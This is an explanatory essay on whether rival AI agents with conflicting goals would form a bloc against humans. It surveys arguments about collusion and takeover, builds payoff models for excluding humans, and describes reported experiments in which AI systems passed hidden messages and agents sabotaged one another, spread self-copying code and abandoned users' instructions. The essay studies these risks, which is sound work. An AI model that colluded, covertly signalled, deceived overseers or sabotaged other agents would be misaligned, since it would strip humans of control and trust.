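# Would AI Agents with Conflicting Goals Unite Against Humans?

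## The argument that rival AI agents would not unite

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act on its surroundings, for example by sending messages, spending money, running programs or steering a machine. Rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the models these agents run on. Businesses, private users and governments put the agents to work, sometimes against one another. People who study the risks of advanced AI have long worried that capable agents might one day act together against the humans they work for. A common reply is that agents from rival developers, working for rival owners, would want different things and would compete with one another instead.

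Whether rival AI agents would unite matters because a united population of them could be very large. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky worked through a simplified case in which a company trains the first AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do. He estimated that the computing power used to train the system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He assumed the copies had only roughly human skill. One objection he often hears is the "balance of power" argument that if many companies and governments have AI, none of them can bring civilisation down. He found this reasonable against many horror stories about new technology. But he thought it offers no protection if AI systems with goals unlike ours are willing to coordinate, because the comparison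 that matters is then between the resources of all AI systems together and those of humans.

### The terms, in one example

Two hypothetical furniture makers, Norden and Calder, compete for the same customers and buy their timber through AI agents that run on different developers' models. Each company is its agent's principal, meaning the person, company or state on whose behalf an agent acts. When a shipment of oak comes up for sale, both agents bid for it. Getting the oak for Norden is an inherited goal, because the agent has it only because Norden assigned it. If Norden withdrew the instruction and its agent still tried to secure something, such as more computing time or a bank account that nobody else could close, that would be one of the agent's own goals.

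An agent is misaligned when it has goals that its developer or principal did not intend. Such an agent need not be hostile. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the law professor Peter Salib said he assumes only that what humans want and what an AI system wants do not overlap perfectly, not that the system's aims are the inverse of ours.

Suppose now that both purchasing agents are misaligned and want money out of their owners' reach. They could stop bidding against each other, route a share of every purchase through a supplier they secretly control, and cover for each other in their reports. This would be a small fraud, but agents that did the same across banks, power grids and armies would form an anti-human bloc, a group of agents that act together to deprive humans of resources or control. Humans would then face exclusion, the loss of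 their resources or their say, whether by force or through agreements that leave them out. Exclusion need not look violent, since Norden's factory could still receive timber after Norden had lost all say over it.

### Three premises

The reply that agents would be too divided comes down to this:

1. Agents built by rivals for different principals will have conflicting goals.
2. Agents with conflicting goals compete instead of forming a lasting bloc.
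3. Without a bloc, humans keep their resources and control.

Much of the argument's appeal is that it does not require agents to be friendly. If its premises hold, humans can be safe among agents that nobody has managed to align.

Premise 1 has two separate grounds. Agents' goals can conflict because their principals' goals do, as when Norden's agent wants the oak because Norden does. They can also conflict because of faulty training, since developers who fail to give their agents the intended goals will presumably fail in different ways. Thane Ruthenis, who rejects the argument, stated this second ground fairly in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*: "If they're misaligned from humanity, they're likely mutually misaligned as well." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with at least human ability across most intellectual tasks.)

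Premise 2 relies on conspiracies being difficult. Members of a bloc must find one another, hide the plan from the humans monitoring them, and agree on how to divide the gains, which each wants to use differently. Any member can betray the others for a reward. Two agents may well collude over a shipment of oak, but the premise concerns only lasting alliances, so the argument can still hold if the pact collapses before humans lose something they cannot get back.

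Behind premise 3 stands ordinary competition. A company whose agent cheats can switch to another developer's, and can set one agent to audit another.

The argument seems weak where it relies on the principals' rivalry to keep their agents apart. The agents that might join a bloc are the misaligned ones, and an agent willing to betray Norden has no obvious reason to continue Norden's feud with Calder. The rivalry may therefore mostly divide obedient agents, which are not the ones people fear, although obedient agents could still help catch the misaligned ones.

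### Who has held the argument

The idea is older than the current AI industry. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, quotes Eric Drexler as writing that "AI systems can control AI systems" and dates the line to 1988. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, helped found the institute. He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the scheme behind the line. He published the full version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), on his site AI Prospects.

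Drexler argues against the "us versus them" picture, in which every clever AI system takes the same side. He proposes splitting a large task among many systems. Competing models draft plans and criticise each other's drafts. Humans choose a plan, with advice from other systems that compete to find its faults. Specialised agents then carry out the steps, while separate systems check budgets and report to people. None of the systems needs to be trustworthy as long as they do not collude, and Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

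| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few actors need to take part | many actors need to take part |
| a partial conspiracy is enough | the plan fails unless everyone joins |
| the actors have similar histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims clash |
| any two of them can communicate freely | information passes only through limited channels |
| they deal with each other repeatedly and see each other's moves | each decides once and sees little |
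| all of them know these circumstances, and know that the others know | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

He argues that sensible engineers would build what the right-hand column describes anyway. For example, a model that stays fixed while working through a series of unrelated problems has no memory of past favours, so no partner can repay it later.

Drexler claims that developers can arrange AI systems so that collusion fails. It does not follow that agents deployed across the economy will fail to unite. Norden's and Calder's agents have different aims, which puts them on the right in the third row. But they belong on the left in other rows, because they meet every week, can write to each other, and do not need every other purchasing agent to join them. Anyone who cites Drexler for premise 2 has to show that agents fall on the right in more than the third row.

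A July 2022 post on the blog Bayesian Investor raised a related doubt. It said Drexler's claim that collusion is avoidable seemed very important and true in a narrow sense, but was likely to make readers underestimate the risk. According to the post, the precautions are not prohibitively burdensome, but they are burdensome enough that a typical software developer would not take them unprompted. The post gave a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas would provide enough time to build something more stable with the help of superhuman advice.

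*Gaming the Future*, from the Foresight Institute, takes the US Constitution as its model, because the framers set institutions against each other and accepted that this would make government slower. In a world of many AI systems with many goals, each small player would have an interest in maintaining the common rules, since those rules let it use the work of all the others. Humans could still take part because even someone who excels at everything gains by specialising and trading for the rest. Drexler's systems fail to collude because of how engineers connect them, whereas Foresight's agents keep the peace because they benefit from trade. The book concedes that the arrangement breaks down if a single entity grows to a size comparable with the rest of the world.

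Despite its optimism, it also warns that agents may be able to inspect one another's programs and bind themselves to agreements in ways that humans cannot, and could use this to "out-cooperate" people. Foresight adds an experiment in which De Witt and colleagues gave an AI system bad inside news about Microsoft, told it not to disclose the news, and allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI system understood the hint and changed its investment advice. The experiment shows that AI systems can pass hidden messages to each other, which any bloc would need, but it is no evidence that they want to form one. Bayesian Investor's political objection is that checks and balances work in the United States because politicians have a limited ability to collude.

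In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) observed that people mostly help and harm one another through roles such as employer, landlord or soldier, and that competition limits the harm. For example, a tenant can move out, and an army faces other armies. AI systems in these roles will face AI competitors, he wrote, while humans will have AI advisers. If an AI system that schedules a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. An AI that ran an army could do substantial damage before its government cut off supplies, but Hanson compares this to a coup, a danger that states already know how to handle. He called it implausible that all AGIs would merge into a single system to escape the limits that competition imposes. In the comments under *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI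 risk*, he doubted that AIs would "naturally form a coalition of them against us".

Hanson's argument depends on a forecast that AI will improve gradually and that many suppliers will offer systems of similar ability. If one developer's system got far ahead, no rival could check it, and the three premises would not apply.

### The opposing claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejected the whole approach in two points of a long list, Yudkowsky (2022), *AGI ruin*. In point 34, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and writes that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". An equilibrium is a stable outcome in which no party can do better by changing course alone. Humans would be left out because they cannot reason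 reliably about the code of such systems, and so cannot tell which promises to believe.

Point 35 of *AGI Ruin* describes a case in which humans ask one AI system to design microscopic machinery and a second to check the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The humans hope that these conflicting goals will keep both systems honest. Instead, the designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, and the checker accepts because it values half a universe of paperclips far more than giving a correct report.

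Yudkowsky fully grants premise 1, with one AI wanting staples and the other paperclips, but disputes premise 2. He supports point 34 only with the remark about code, and offers no model or other evidence. The bargain in point 35 works only if the checker can verify the designer's commitment, which Yudkowsky says rules out human-level intelligences. Both points, like Drexler's proposal, therefore concern systems far above human ability, and neither settles how weaker agents would behave.

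Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the same answer for general readers on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* argues that AIs clever enough to matter would "likely collude". It compares them to feuding sociopaths in a city nominally ruled by a few children, who pay informers from a treasure chest. The payments work until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares add that misaligned AIs helping humans build an aligned superintelligence would lose their last chance at power when the work succeeds, so they would have the most reason to look for allies just before then.

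A second page, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* on If Anyone Builds It, disputes Foresight's hope that agents will want common rules. It argues that agents may want rules but apply them only among themselves, just as a farmer who takes eggs from his hens is not assumed to steal from his neighbours. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, had made a similar point to Hanson using a historical example, in the comments under the *Linkpost*. European powers fought one another constantly and still divided up much of the world among themselves, often at the expense of their own local allies. If agents behaved likewise, they could compete furiously with one another while excluding humans, and premise 2, which treats these as alternatives, would be wrong.

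Bayesian Investor expected the truth to lie between Foresight's view and Yudkowsky's but could not say which was closer. Bayesian Investor attributed part of the disagreement to different assumptions about the gap in ability between AIs and humans. Foresight has in mind inequalities like those within human societies, while Yudkowsky has in mind something more like the gap between humans and apes, where "chimpanzees are not helped much by a better balance of power among humans".

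### What each premise depends on

Premise 1 requires that rival agents' goals would still conflict if the agents stopped obeying their principals. That depends on whether a disobedient agent would continue its principal's disputes. It also depends on how much rival developers' models differ, since companies that train on similar data with similar methods may end up with similar agents.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Goals can differ without being opposed, and two agents that want different things may both do better by taking from humans and dividing the proceeds. How far this holds can partly be calculated. Experiments can test whether copies of one model cooperate with each other and whether agents from different developers do. An alliance would also have to hold together after defeating humans, when each member might fear that the others would turn on it, though agents able to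 make binding agreements would have less to fear. Some agents might give human interests enough weight to refuse to join, inform on the others or fight on the human side, which would support premise 2 for a reason that has little to do with rivalry.

Premise 3 can fail even if the other two are true. Suppose Norden keeps people in charge of its purchasing and Calder leaves everything to its agent, which is faster and cheaper. Norden loses customers until it does the same. If this happened across an economy, humans could be left with little say over their own affairs even though no agents had conspired.

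## Different goals and opposed goals

According to premise 2, agents with conflicting goals compete instead of forming a lasting bloc. People call goals "conflicting" when they are different and when they are opposed, and only one of these meanings supports the premise.

Two agents have opposed goals when they rank all possible outcomes in opposite order, so any change that helps one hurts the other. They have divergent goals when they want different things but some plan available to them would leave both better off than they are now.

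Two chess players who care only about winning their game have opposed goals. The goals of Norden's and Calder's purchasing agents are nearly opposed when a single shipment of oak is for sale, since only one company can have it. But both companies also want to pay less. If the agents took turns and kept their bids low, each company would get half the shipments at a better price. Their goals are therefore divergent rather than opposed, even though they bid against each other at every sale.

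The same distinction came up in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum that began with Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). The post proposed giving AI agents legal rights, such as owning property, so that misaligned ones would have less reason to deceive or fight humans. A commenter, aogara, agreed, arguing that cooperation is impossible only if two agents' goals are "perfect inverses", and that if the agents share a preference for some outcomes over others, good institutions can bring them to cooperate, as guarantees of religious liberty did after Europe's wars of religion. The commenter meant this to reassure people about relations between humans and AIs, but the reasoning applies just as well to two AIs deciding whether to cooperate against humans.

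Three or more agents also cannot all be completely opposed to one another. If B wants exactly the reverse of what A wants, and C wants exactly the reverse of what B wants, then A and C want the same thing. The closest a larger group can come is a contest over a fixed total, and even then two members can gain together by taking from a third.

Conflicting goals prevent AI agents from forming a bloc against humans only if there is no way to exclude humans and divide the gains that leaves every member of the bloc better off than before. Agents that would do different things with the world may still have such a deal available.

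### Why exclusion could benefit agents with almost any goal

An agent that wants to prove theorems needs computers and electricity, and one that wants to make paperclips needs steel and electricity. The two would disagree about how to use a power station, but each would prefer half its output to none. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, including resources, freedom of action and their own survival.

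Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to groups of agents in the discussion under Barnett's essay. Barnett had imagined an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If the law let it own property, it would do better to buy and manufacture paperclips openly, because theft or fraud could get it deactivated, and then it would make none. Byrnes replied that the same reasoning goes further. An AI that can own property gets more paperclips than one that can't, and an AI that can own property and also start pandemics may get more still, because AIs don't fall ill.

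On 10 December 2024 Byrnes extended this from one AI to all of them. If AIs don't intrinsically care about humans, he wrote, "there's a possible Pareto-improvement for all AIs", in which they agree to wipe out humans and take their possessions. A Pareto improvement makes some parties better off and none worse off, and Byrnes was counting only the AIs. Two days later he repeated the point and added that the AIs would also benefit from looser rules on air pollution. He saw nothing comparable among rival companies or governments, because the humans who still run them need breathable air.

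The argument has two steps, and the first is stronger. If the AIs place no value on humans and humans hold something worth taking, it follows fairly directly that such a plan exists. Byrnes's claim that the AIs would manage to carry it out depends on his assumption that they are very competent and selfish.

If Anyone Builds It supports the first step with a thought experiment about a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the city's human residents would soon hold nearly all the power, and they think human ownership of most of the Earth would be similarly unstable once much more capable AIs exist. The example works because mice cannot defend their property or offer the residents much in exchange for it. How soon humans would be in that position is part of the dispute.

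### A worked example

Suppose three agents hold 20 units each of a resource everybody can use, such as money, computing power or electricity, and humans hold 40. By excluding humans, the agents would gain those 40 units but lose 10 in all, for instance through sabotage of their equipment. If they shared the net gain of 30 equally, each would get 10 more units and end with 30 instead of 20. This holds whether an agent wants the units for theorems, paperclips or anything else that more units would help with.

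The table below changes the assumptions one at a time, except that the fourth row continues from the third.

| Assumption | Each agent without exclusion | Each agent with exclusion | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Trade with humans is worth 12 to each agent | 32 | 30 | No |
| One agent counts each unit humans lose as half a unit of its own | 20 | 30 for two agents; worth 10 to the third | The third refuses |
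| The third agent resists and raises the cost to 45 | 20 | 17.5 for the other two | No |
| Each agent cares only about its lead over the others | Lead of 0 | Lead of 0 | No gain |

**Trade.** Exclusion ends trade with humans, so each agent gives up 12 units to gain 10. If only two of the agents traded with humans, the bloc could still form. The two would lose 24 units of trade between them, less than the gain of 30, and the three could all come out ahead by dividing the remaining 90 units as 34, 34 and 22. Trade therefore deters the bloc only if its total value to the agents is greater than the gain from exclusion. It protects humans only while they have something to sell that the agents couldn't take. Human labour may qualify for a while, but a bloc could seize land, factories and shares.

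**Concern for humans.** The third agent gains 10 units from an equal share, but it counts the humans' loss of 40 as a loss of 20, so it ends up worse off. An agent that gives human losses any weight above a quarter would refuse an equal share. The other two could offer it more, though. With 42 units, it would come out ahead even after subtracting 20 for the humans, and the others would still have 24 each. To refuse every offer that leaves the other two better off, the agent must value a human unit at least three quarters as much as its own.

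The third agent does little to help humans if it only refuses to join. If the cost stayed at 10, the other two would split the remaining 30 units and end with 35 each, more than they would have had with its help. The third agent has to raise the cost of excluding humans, for example by informing them or defending their property. At a cost of 45, the other two would spend more than the 40 units they took. But if they could also seize the third agent's 20 units, they would take 60 units and end with 27.5 each. It is uncertain how many agents would take that risk to defend humans.

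**Rivalry.** The last row is the only one in which a conflict between the agents makes the difference. If each cares only about its lead, moving from 20 each to 30 each changes nothing, and an unequal division helps one agent only by hurting another. Premise 2 requires all three to gain, which is impossible here. Two of them could still gain by excluding both the humans and the third agent from the proceeds. They would then have 35 units each and the third 20, so each of the two would be 7.5 units ahead of the average of its rivals, having started level.

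The rivalry also has to be intense to keep agents from joining together. Suppose each agent values its own units but subtracts a fraction s of whatever each rival gains. If three agents get 10 units each, each has a net gain of 10 − 20s, which is positive whenever s is below one half. Agents that mildly dislike each other's success would still join. Companies fighting over market share and states that fear one another's armies can care that strongly about their relative position, but AI agents that had stopped obeying them might not.

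An agent that wants to make staples because of a mistake in training has a goal opposed to a paperclip maker's only if it also wants fewer paperclips or wants to be ahead of other agents. Different mistakes in training should therefore mostly produce goals that are different but not opposed, though nobody has good evidence about the goals such mistakes would give to agents much more capable than today's.

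### What humans could keep by bargaining

Barnett took a general reason for expecting peace from the political scientist James Fearon. In a 1995 paper, Fearon argued that differing values alone do not explain wars between rational parties. Fighting destroys things, so there is normally some settlement both sides prefer to war, and wars happen when the parties fail to reach it.

In the example, a fight would waste 10 units. Humans could instead offer to hand over 35 of their 40 units. The agents would then have 95 units between them, or about 31.7 each, which is more than the 30 they'd each get by fighting. Humans would keep 5 instead of nothing. The agents will accept a bargain like this only if humans keep no more than the 10 units a fight would waste, plus the value of any trade with humans. If agents become so strong that excluding humans would waste only 1 unit, humans can keep at most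 1, plus the value of trade.

Byrnes objected that a settlement of this kind is extortion. As agents grow stronger, he argued, they lose less by going to war and gain less from keeping humans alive. Eventually the "deal" may be that humans can die painlessly if they don't resist, which would still be better for both sides than a fight in which humans die violently and the AIs suffer losses. He also pointed out that some harms can't be prevented by a deal. For example, an AI might benefit from secretly starting a pandemic but be unable to threaten one openly, because the threat would expose it.

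Barnett replied that extortion by AIs could happen, but he doubted that it would leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because "the economy is fundamentally positive-sum". He thought AIs would create so much that humans could retire comfortably on a small share, which would satisfy him. He acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this view.

Whether Barnett's answer works depends on how the losses from excluding humans change as the economy grows. Suppose a war to exclude humans would waste 10 of the economy's 100 units, and agents then expand the total to 1,000. If the war would still waste a tenth of the total, the agents would let humans keep up to 100 units to avoid it, more than the 40 they had at first. If it would still waste only 10 units, humans could keep no more than 10 and would be poorer than before. Barnett explained why the total would grow, but he gave less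 reason to think that the losses from a war would grow with it.

In the same reply he offered a second reason for calm, that weak groups aren't worth attacking. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in a modern person's way, so nobody gains by eliminating them. As humans matter less to the economy, AIs will find it easier to harm them but have less reason to. But the comparison fits a world in which humans have already lost most of what they owned. In the example humans hold 40% of everything, and the agents would move against them to get it even if they posed no threat.

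Barnett's point does apply to killing people after taking their property. A commenter on the LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing humans would give an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The commenter still thought a takeover had about an even chance of causing billions of deaths, partly because developing the Earth as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Humans could therefore lose all control over the future to agents with almost no reason to kill them.

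Barnett also suggested that AIs might protect weaker parties for selfish reasons. People respect the property of the old partly because they expect to be old themselves, and an AI could expect newer models to overtake it. In the example, this gives each agent another reason not to exclude the humans, since an agent that helps take their 40 units may be teaching the other two to take its own. Byrnes doubted that such a norm would hold among agents that feel no attachment to norms. He argued that only force would maintain the rules, and that a broad coalition could break them to adopt new rules that suit all its members better. Fear of betrayal among the winners could still deter a bloc, but that fear has little to do with whether their goals differ.

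### When joining is worth the risk

The example has assumed so far that exclusion always succeeds. In practice a bloc could fail, and its members would have to weigh that risk. An agent that maximises its expected payoff joins when

p·W + (1−p)·L > S

Here p is the chance that the bloc succeeds, W is the agent's payoff if the bloc succeeds, L is its payoff if the bloc fails, and S is its payoff from the status quo. If W is larger than L, the condition is the same as p > (S − L)/(W − L).

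With the original numbers, W is 30 and S is 20. If humans would respond to a failed attempt by deleting the agent, L is 0, and the agent joins only if it thinks the chance of success is above two thirds. If humans would instead cut its budget to 12 units, a chance of about 44% is enough. If deletion remains the penalty but humans treat agents well enough to raise the status quo to 26 units, the agent needs a chance of about 87%.

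W, L and S all depend on the agent's goals, because each measures how good a situation is by that agent's standards:

- An agent that only wants to make a thousand paperclips, and can already do so with 20 units, has no use for 30. For that agent W is no higher than S, and no chance of success makes the risk worthwhile.
- A deadline has a similar effect. An agent that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that needs a year.
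- L is less frightening to an agent whose task ends tonight than to one with plans for the next century, since deletion tomorrow costs the first agent nothing.
- Concern for humans lowers W, and intense rivalry with other members of the bloc lowers it too.

The chance of success p depends mainly on the agents' abilities, their number and human defences. Goals affect it indirectly, because an agent that cares about humans may report the others.

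*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that the classic case for AI takeover relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over very easily, by many different methods and with a chance of success close to 1. The penalty for failure then hardly matters, so even a small use for extra power would give an agent reason enough to try. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to check its work and make spares.

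If takeover is hard, such an AI has little reason to try. If W is 21, S is 20 and L is 0, extra power is worth only one more unit to the agent, so it must be more than 95% sure of success before trying makes sense. Carlsmith concluded that for AIs of moderate ability, one has to ask how much they would dislike failing and how much better success would be for them than the best harmless alternative. Imperfect training against lying or hacking can also help more when there are only a few routes to takeover, because an agent that won't hack may have no other route.

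This weakens the argument that every agent would gain from exclusion, since an agent that would gain from success may still be right not to gamble on it. But it doesn't make rivalry more protective, because an alliance can raise p, the chance of success. Carlsmith himself was more hopeful about avoiding a world where one AI could take over alone than one where AIs with different values could do it together.

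In a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Barnett argued that violent takeover has costs even for the winner. When another reader took him to be denying that takeover would be easy, he answered that it could be "both possible and easy without being rational". This corresponds to the table's row with valuable trade, where exclusion always succeeds but leaves each agent with 30 units instead of 32.

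Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for keeping untrusted AIs under control, commented on Barnett's essay in June 2025. He mostly sided with Byrnes, and thought the main disagreement was that Barnett expected AI abilities to develop more gradually and be spread more widely. He preferred to pay AIs for their work and also use security measures to stop them abusing their access. Payment raises S, and the security measures lower p. Barnett objected that a promise of payment means little to an AI without legal rights. If an AI can be stored indefinitely as inactive data after admitting to unintended goals, it has no good reason to believe that it will ever spend the money. An agent that thinks this way would not raise its estimate of S.

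### A formal model of confrontation

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (January 2026), Denis Saklakov calculates how patient an agent must be for confronting humans to bring more reward than cooperating with them. His model has a single AGI that receives a fixed reward at each time step. While it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability q at each step. It can instead confront them. This always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown, but it subtracts C from the agent's reward once. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward one step away is worth γ times as much as the same reward now.

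If one step's reward counts as 1, cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ(1−q)), and confronting at once is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. Confrontation pays when its cost is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−q))

A patient agent with γ = 0.99 that faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step has C* = 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so it would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to be safe from shutdown. For γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, C* falls to about 3.7. An agent with γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk would not confront humans even if there were no penalty beyond the lost turn, because it values future reward too little to give up a turn now.

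These results fit the joining condition with p = 1, where W is the value of confronting and S is the value of cooperating. L drops out because confrontation never fails. Suppose instead that confrontation can fail, that failure leads to immediate shutdown, and that the agent loses 1 unit by trying, whether or not it succeeds. The patient agent should then try only if its chance of success is above about 52%, and the agent with γ = 0.9 only if its chance is above about 70%.

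Saklakov also claimed that almost any misaligned agent has an incentive to take control, whatever its goal. He relied on a 2021 theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues about how often avoiding shutdown serves randomly chosen goals. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. Saklakov's own formula also counts against the broad claim, since an agent does better by cooperating if it is impatient or would lose a lot by fighting. Thorstad's criticism doesn't affect the thresholds, because the formula doesn't depend on Turner's theorem.

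The agent in this model confronts humans only to avoid shutdown. It gains none of their property, which was the only motive in the example of the 40 units. Actual agents could have both motives. A promise not to delete agents would address the motive to avoid shutdown, but the motive to take property would remain as long as humans owned anything worth taking. Saklakov also pointed out that distrust can cause the conflict that humans fear. If humans expect an agent to gain by confronting them, they have reason to shut it down first, and an agent that foresees this has more reason to act early.

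Saklakov discussed the case of several AGIs only informally. He thought two misaligned systems might cooperate against humans, or one might strike first to get ahead of the other. He conjectured that a single agent with something to gain from seizing power could be enough to draw the rest into a conflict. He compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters catch a stag only if enough of them take part, and anyone who doubts the others does better hunting hares alone.

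The three agents in the example could face the same problem. Suppose that an attempt by all three succeeds 90% of the time, an attempt by two succeeds half the time, and failure leaves the members with nothing. If an agent expects both of the others to join, joining is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 units to it, which is more than the 20 it already has. If it expects only one other to join, success would give the two of them 35 units each, but a half chance of 35 is worth only 17.5, so it does better to stay out. All three joining and none joining are therefore both stable outcomes. Each agent's goals are the same in both, and which one occurs depends on what each agent expects the others to do.

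## Conflicts that agents take over from their principals

The three agents in those examples wanted the units for themselves, whereas Norden's purchasing agent bids against Calder's agent only because Norden told it to. The two agents are in conflict as long as they both do their jobs, but the conflicting goals are those of the two companies.

To test whether its agent's goal is only inherited, Norden could cancel the order for oak and see whether the agent stops bidding. This would catch only clumsy agents, because one that secretly wanted its own bank account would stop as promptly as an honest one.

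### Where a conflict comes from

Sometimes agents have no reason to fight from either source. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents had the same task, searching 15 open-source programs for security flaws, and could talk on a forum. They built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws.

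The table sets this case beside the other combinations. An agent with no goals of its own belongs in the left-hand column.

| | The agents' own goals are not opposed | The agents' own goals are opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Principals are not rivals | 45 agents look for flaws in the same programs for one company | Two of Norden's agents each want to be the only agent running on Norden's computers |
| Principals are rivals | Norden's and Calder's agents bid against each other, and each would like money its owner can't touch | An American and a Chinese military agent each want to end up stronger than the other, whoever gives the orders |

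The argument that agents would be too divided to unite works only if they are in the right-hand column. People usually support it by pointing out that OpenAI competes with Anthropic, or the United States with China, but this only shows that the agents are in the bottom row. In the top right-hand cell, Norden's two agents would obstruct each other even though Norden wants them to work together. This conflict does not require any rivalry between companies, and Norden could not end it by changing the agents' instructions.

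### Loyal agents and disloyal ones

Most of the disagreement concerns the bottom left-hand cell, where principals are rivals but their agents' own goals are not opposed. A simple rule shows what the principals' rivalry contributes there. Suppose an agent gives weight λ to its principal's interests and 1 − λ to its own. A pact with the rival's agent would bring it a gain of G and cost its principal D. The agent joins when

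(1 − λ)·G > λ·D

If G is 10 and D is 20, the agent joins if λ is below one third. Suppose Norden hates Calder so much that any truce between their agents counts as a defeat, which raises D to 40. The agent then joins only if λ is below one fifth, so an agent with λ = 0.25 that would have joined before now refuses. An agent with λ = 0 joins in both cases, because it doesn't care what Norden loses. Rivalry between principals can therefore deter agents that are partly loyal, but not agents with no loyalty.

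Suppose Calder and Norden each run 100 agents, and 10 of each company's agents are disloyal. Those 20 can work together, while the 180 loyal agents remain split into two competing groups of 90. The rivalry may help expose the 20, since Calder's loyal agents have a motive to look for faults in Norden's. But if Calder learned that one of Norden's agents was stealing, it might prefer to say nothing, and if it did warn Norden, Norden might suspect a trick.

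A reasonable objection is that a goal an agent first pursues for its principal could become its own. AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how this might happen. During training, an agent learns to gather information, accumulate resources and flatter people because doing so helps it complete tasks. At first it does these things in order to be a better assistant. Reasoning back to that purpose every time uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habits. The story's misaligned system, Agent-4, ends up with drives such as writing code that works, along with less explicit drives to gain knowledge and power.

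If goals form like this, the ones that last should be those that were useful across many tasks. Beating Calder is unlikely to be one of them, since the developer may sell the same model to both companies. A general desire to win is more plausible. But a model that a government had trained for years to defeat one enemy might come to want that enemy's defeat for its own sake. Agents therefore seem most likely to adopt their principals' conflicts in armies and intelligence services, although nobody has shown this happening.

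A disloyal agent could also continue its principal's feud to hide its disloyalty. Agent-4 mostly does the work its developer assigns, partly because training gave it the impulse to and partly because its developer would notice if it stopped being useful and train the behaviour away. Norden's agent could likewise outbid Calder's on nine shipments and rig the tenth, so vigorous competition between two agents is weak evidence that they have no pact.

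### Three agents and one program

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on agents whose instructions could not all be carried out. Its researchers had seen a similar clash in real use. They gave three instances of the same Claude model their own virtual computers and access to a fourth, which held an application's Python server software. They told each instance to rewrite the software in a different language. According to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026), the languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript. At first, no instance knew that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

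The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' software. They disguised their own programs as a rival's to get past the rival's defences. Some of the malicious code copied itself. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, told TechRadar that two agents with overlapping tasks could cause a security incident simply because neither understood what the other intended or had authority to do.

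Anthropic sorted the runs into those settled by force, those in which all but one agent gave up, those in which all agents agreed on a resolution, and those that never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs were settled by force or never settled, and dozens remained unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Anthropic attributed the older models' behaviour to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

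The agents made truces when they worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, left written apologies, explained the situation and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had not. The Mythos models were not always gentler, though. They often locked the others out first, and in some runs they then reversed the lockout and made peace.

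In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a tournament, comparing how well the application performed in each language and letting the winner have the software. The Rust agent proposed the contest knowing that Rust would probably win, and warned itself in its private reasoning not to look as if it was "metric shopping". After Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the software and abandoned their users' instructions.

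This experiment is the best evidence so far on how inherited conflicts behave. The agents were copies of one model, and nothing suggests that any of them cared about Go or Rust beyond its instructions. Different instructions were still enough to make them sabotage one another, so a shared origin does not guarantee that agents will get along. But newer models stopped fighting far more often once they understood the conflict, and Mythos 5 made peace so readily that rival principals may not be enough to keep agents from uniting.

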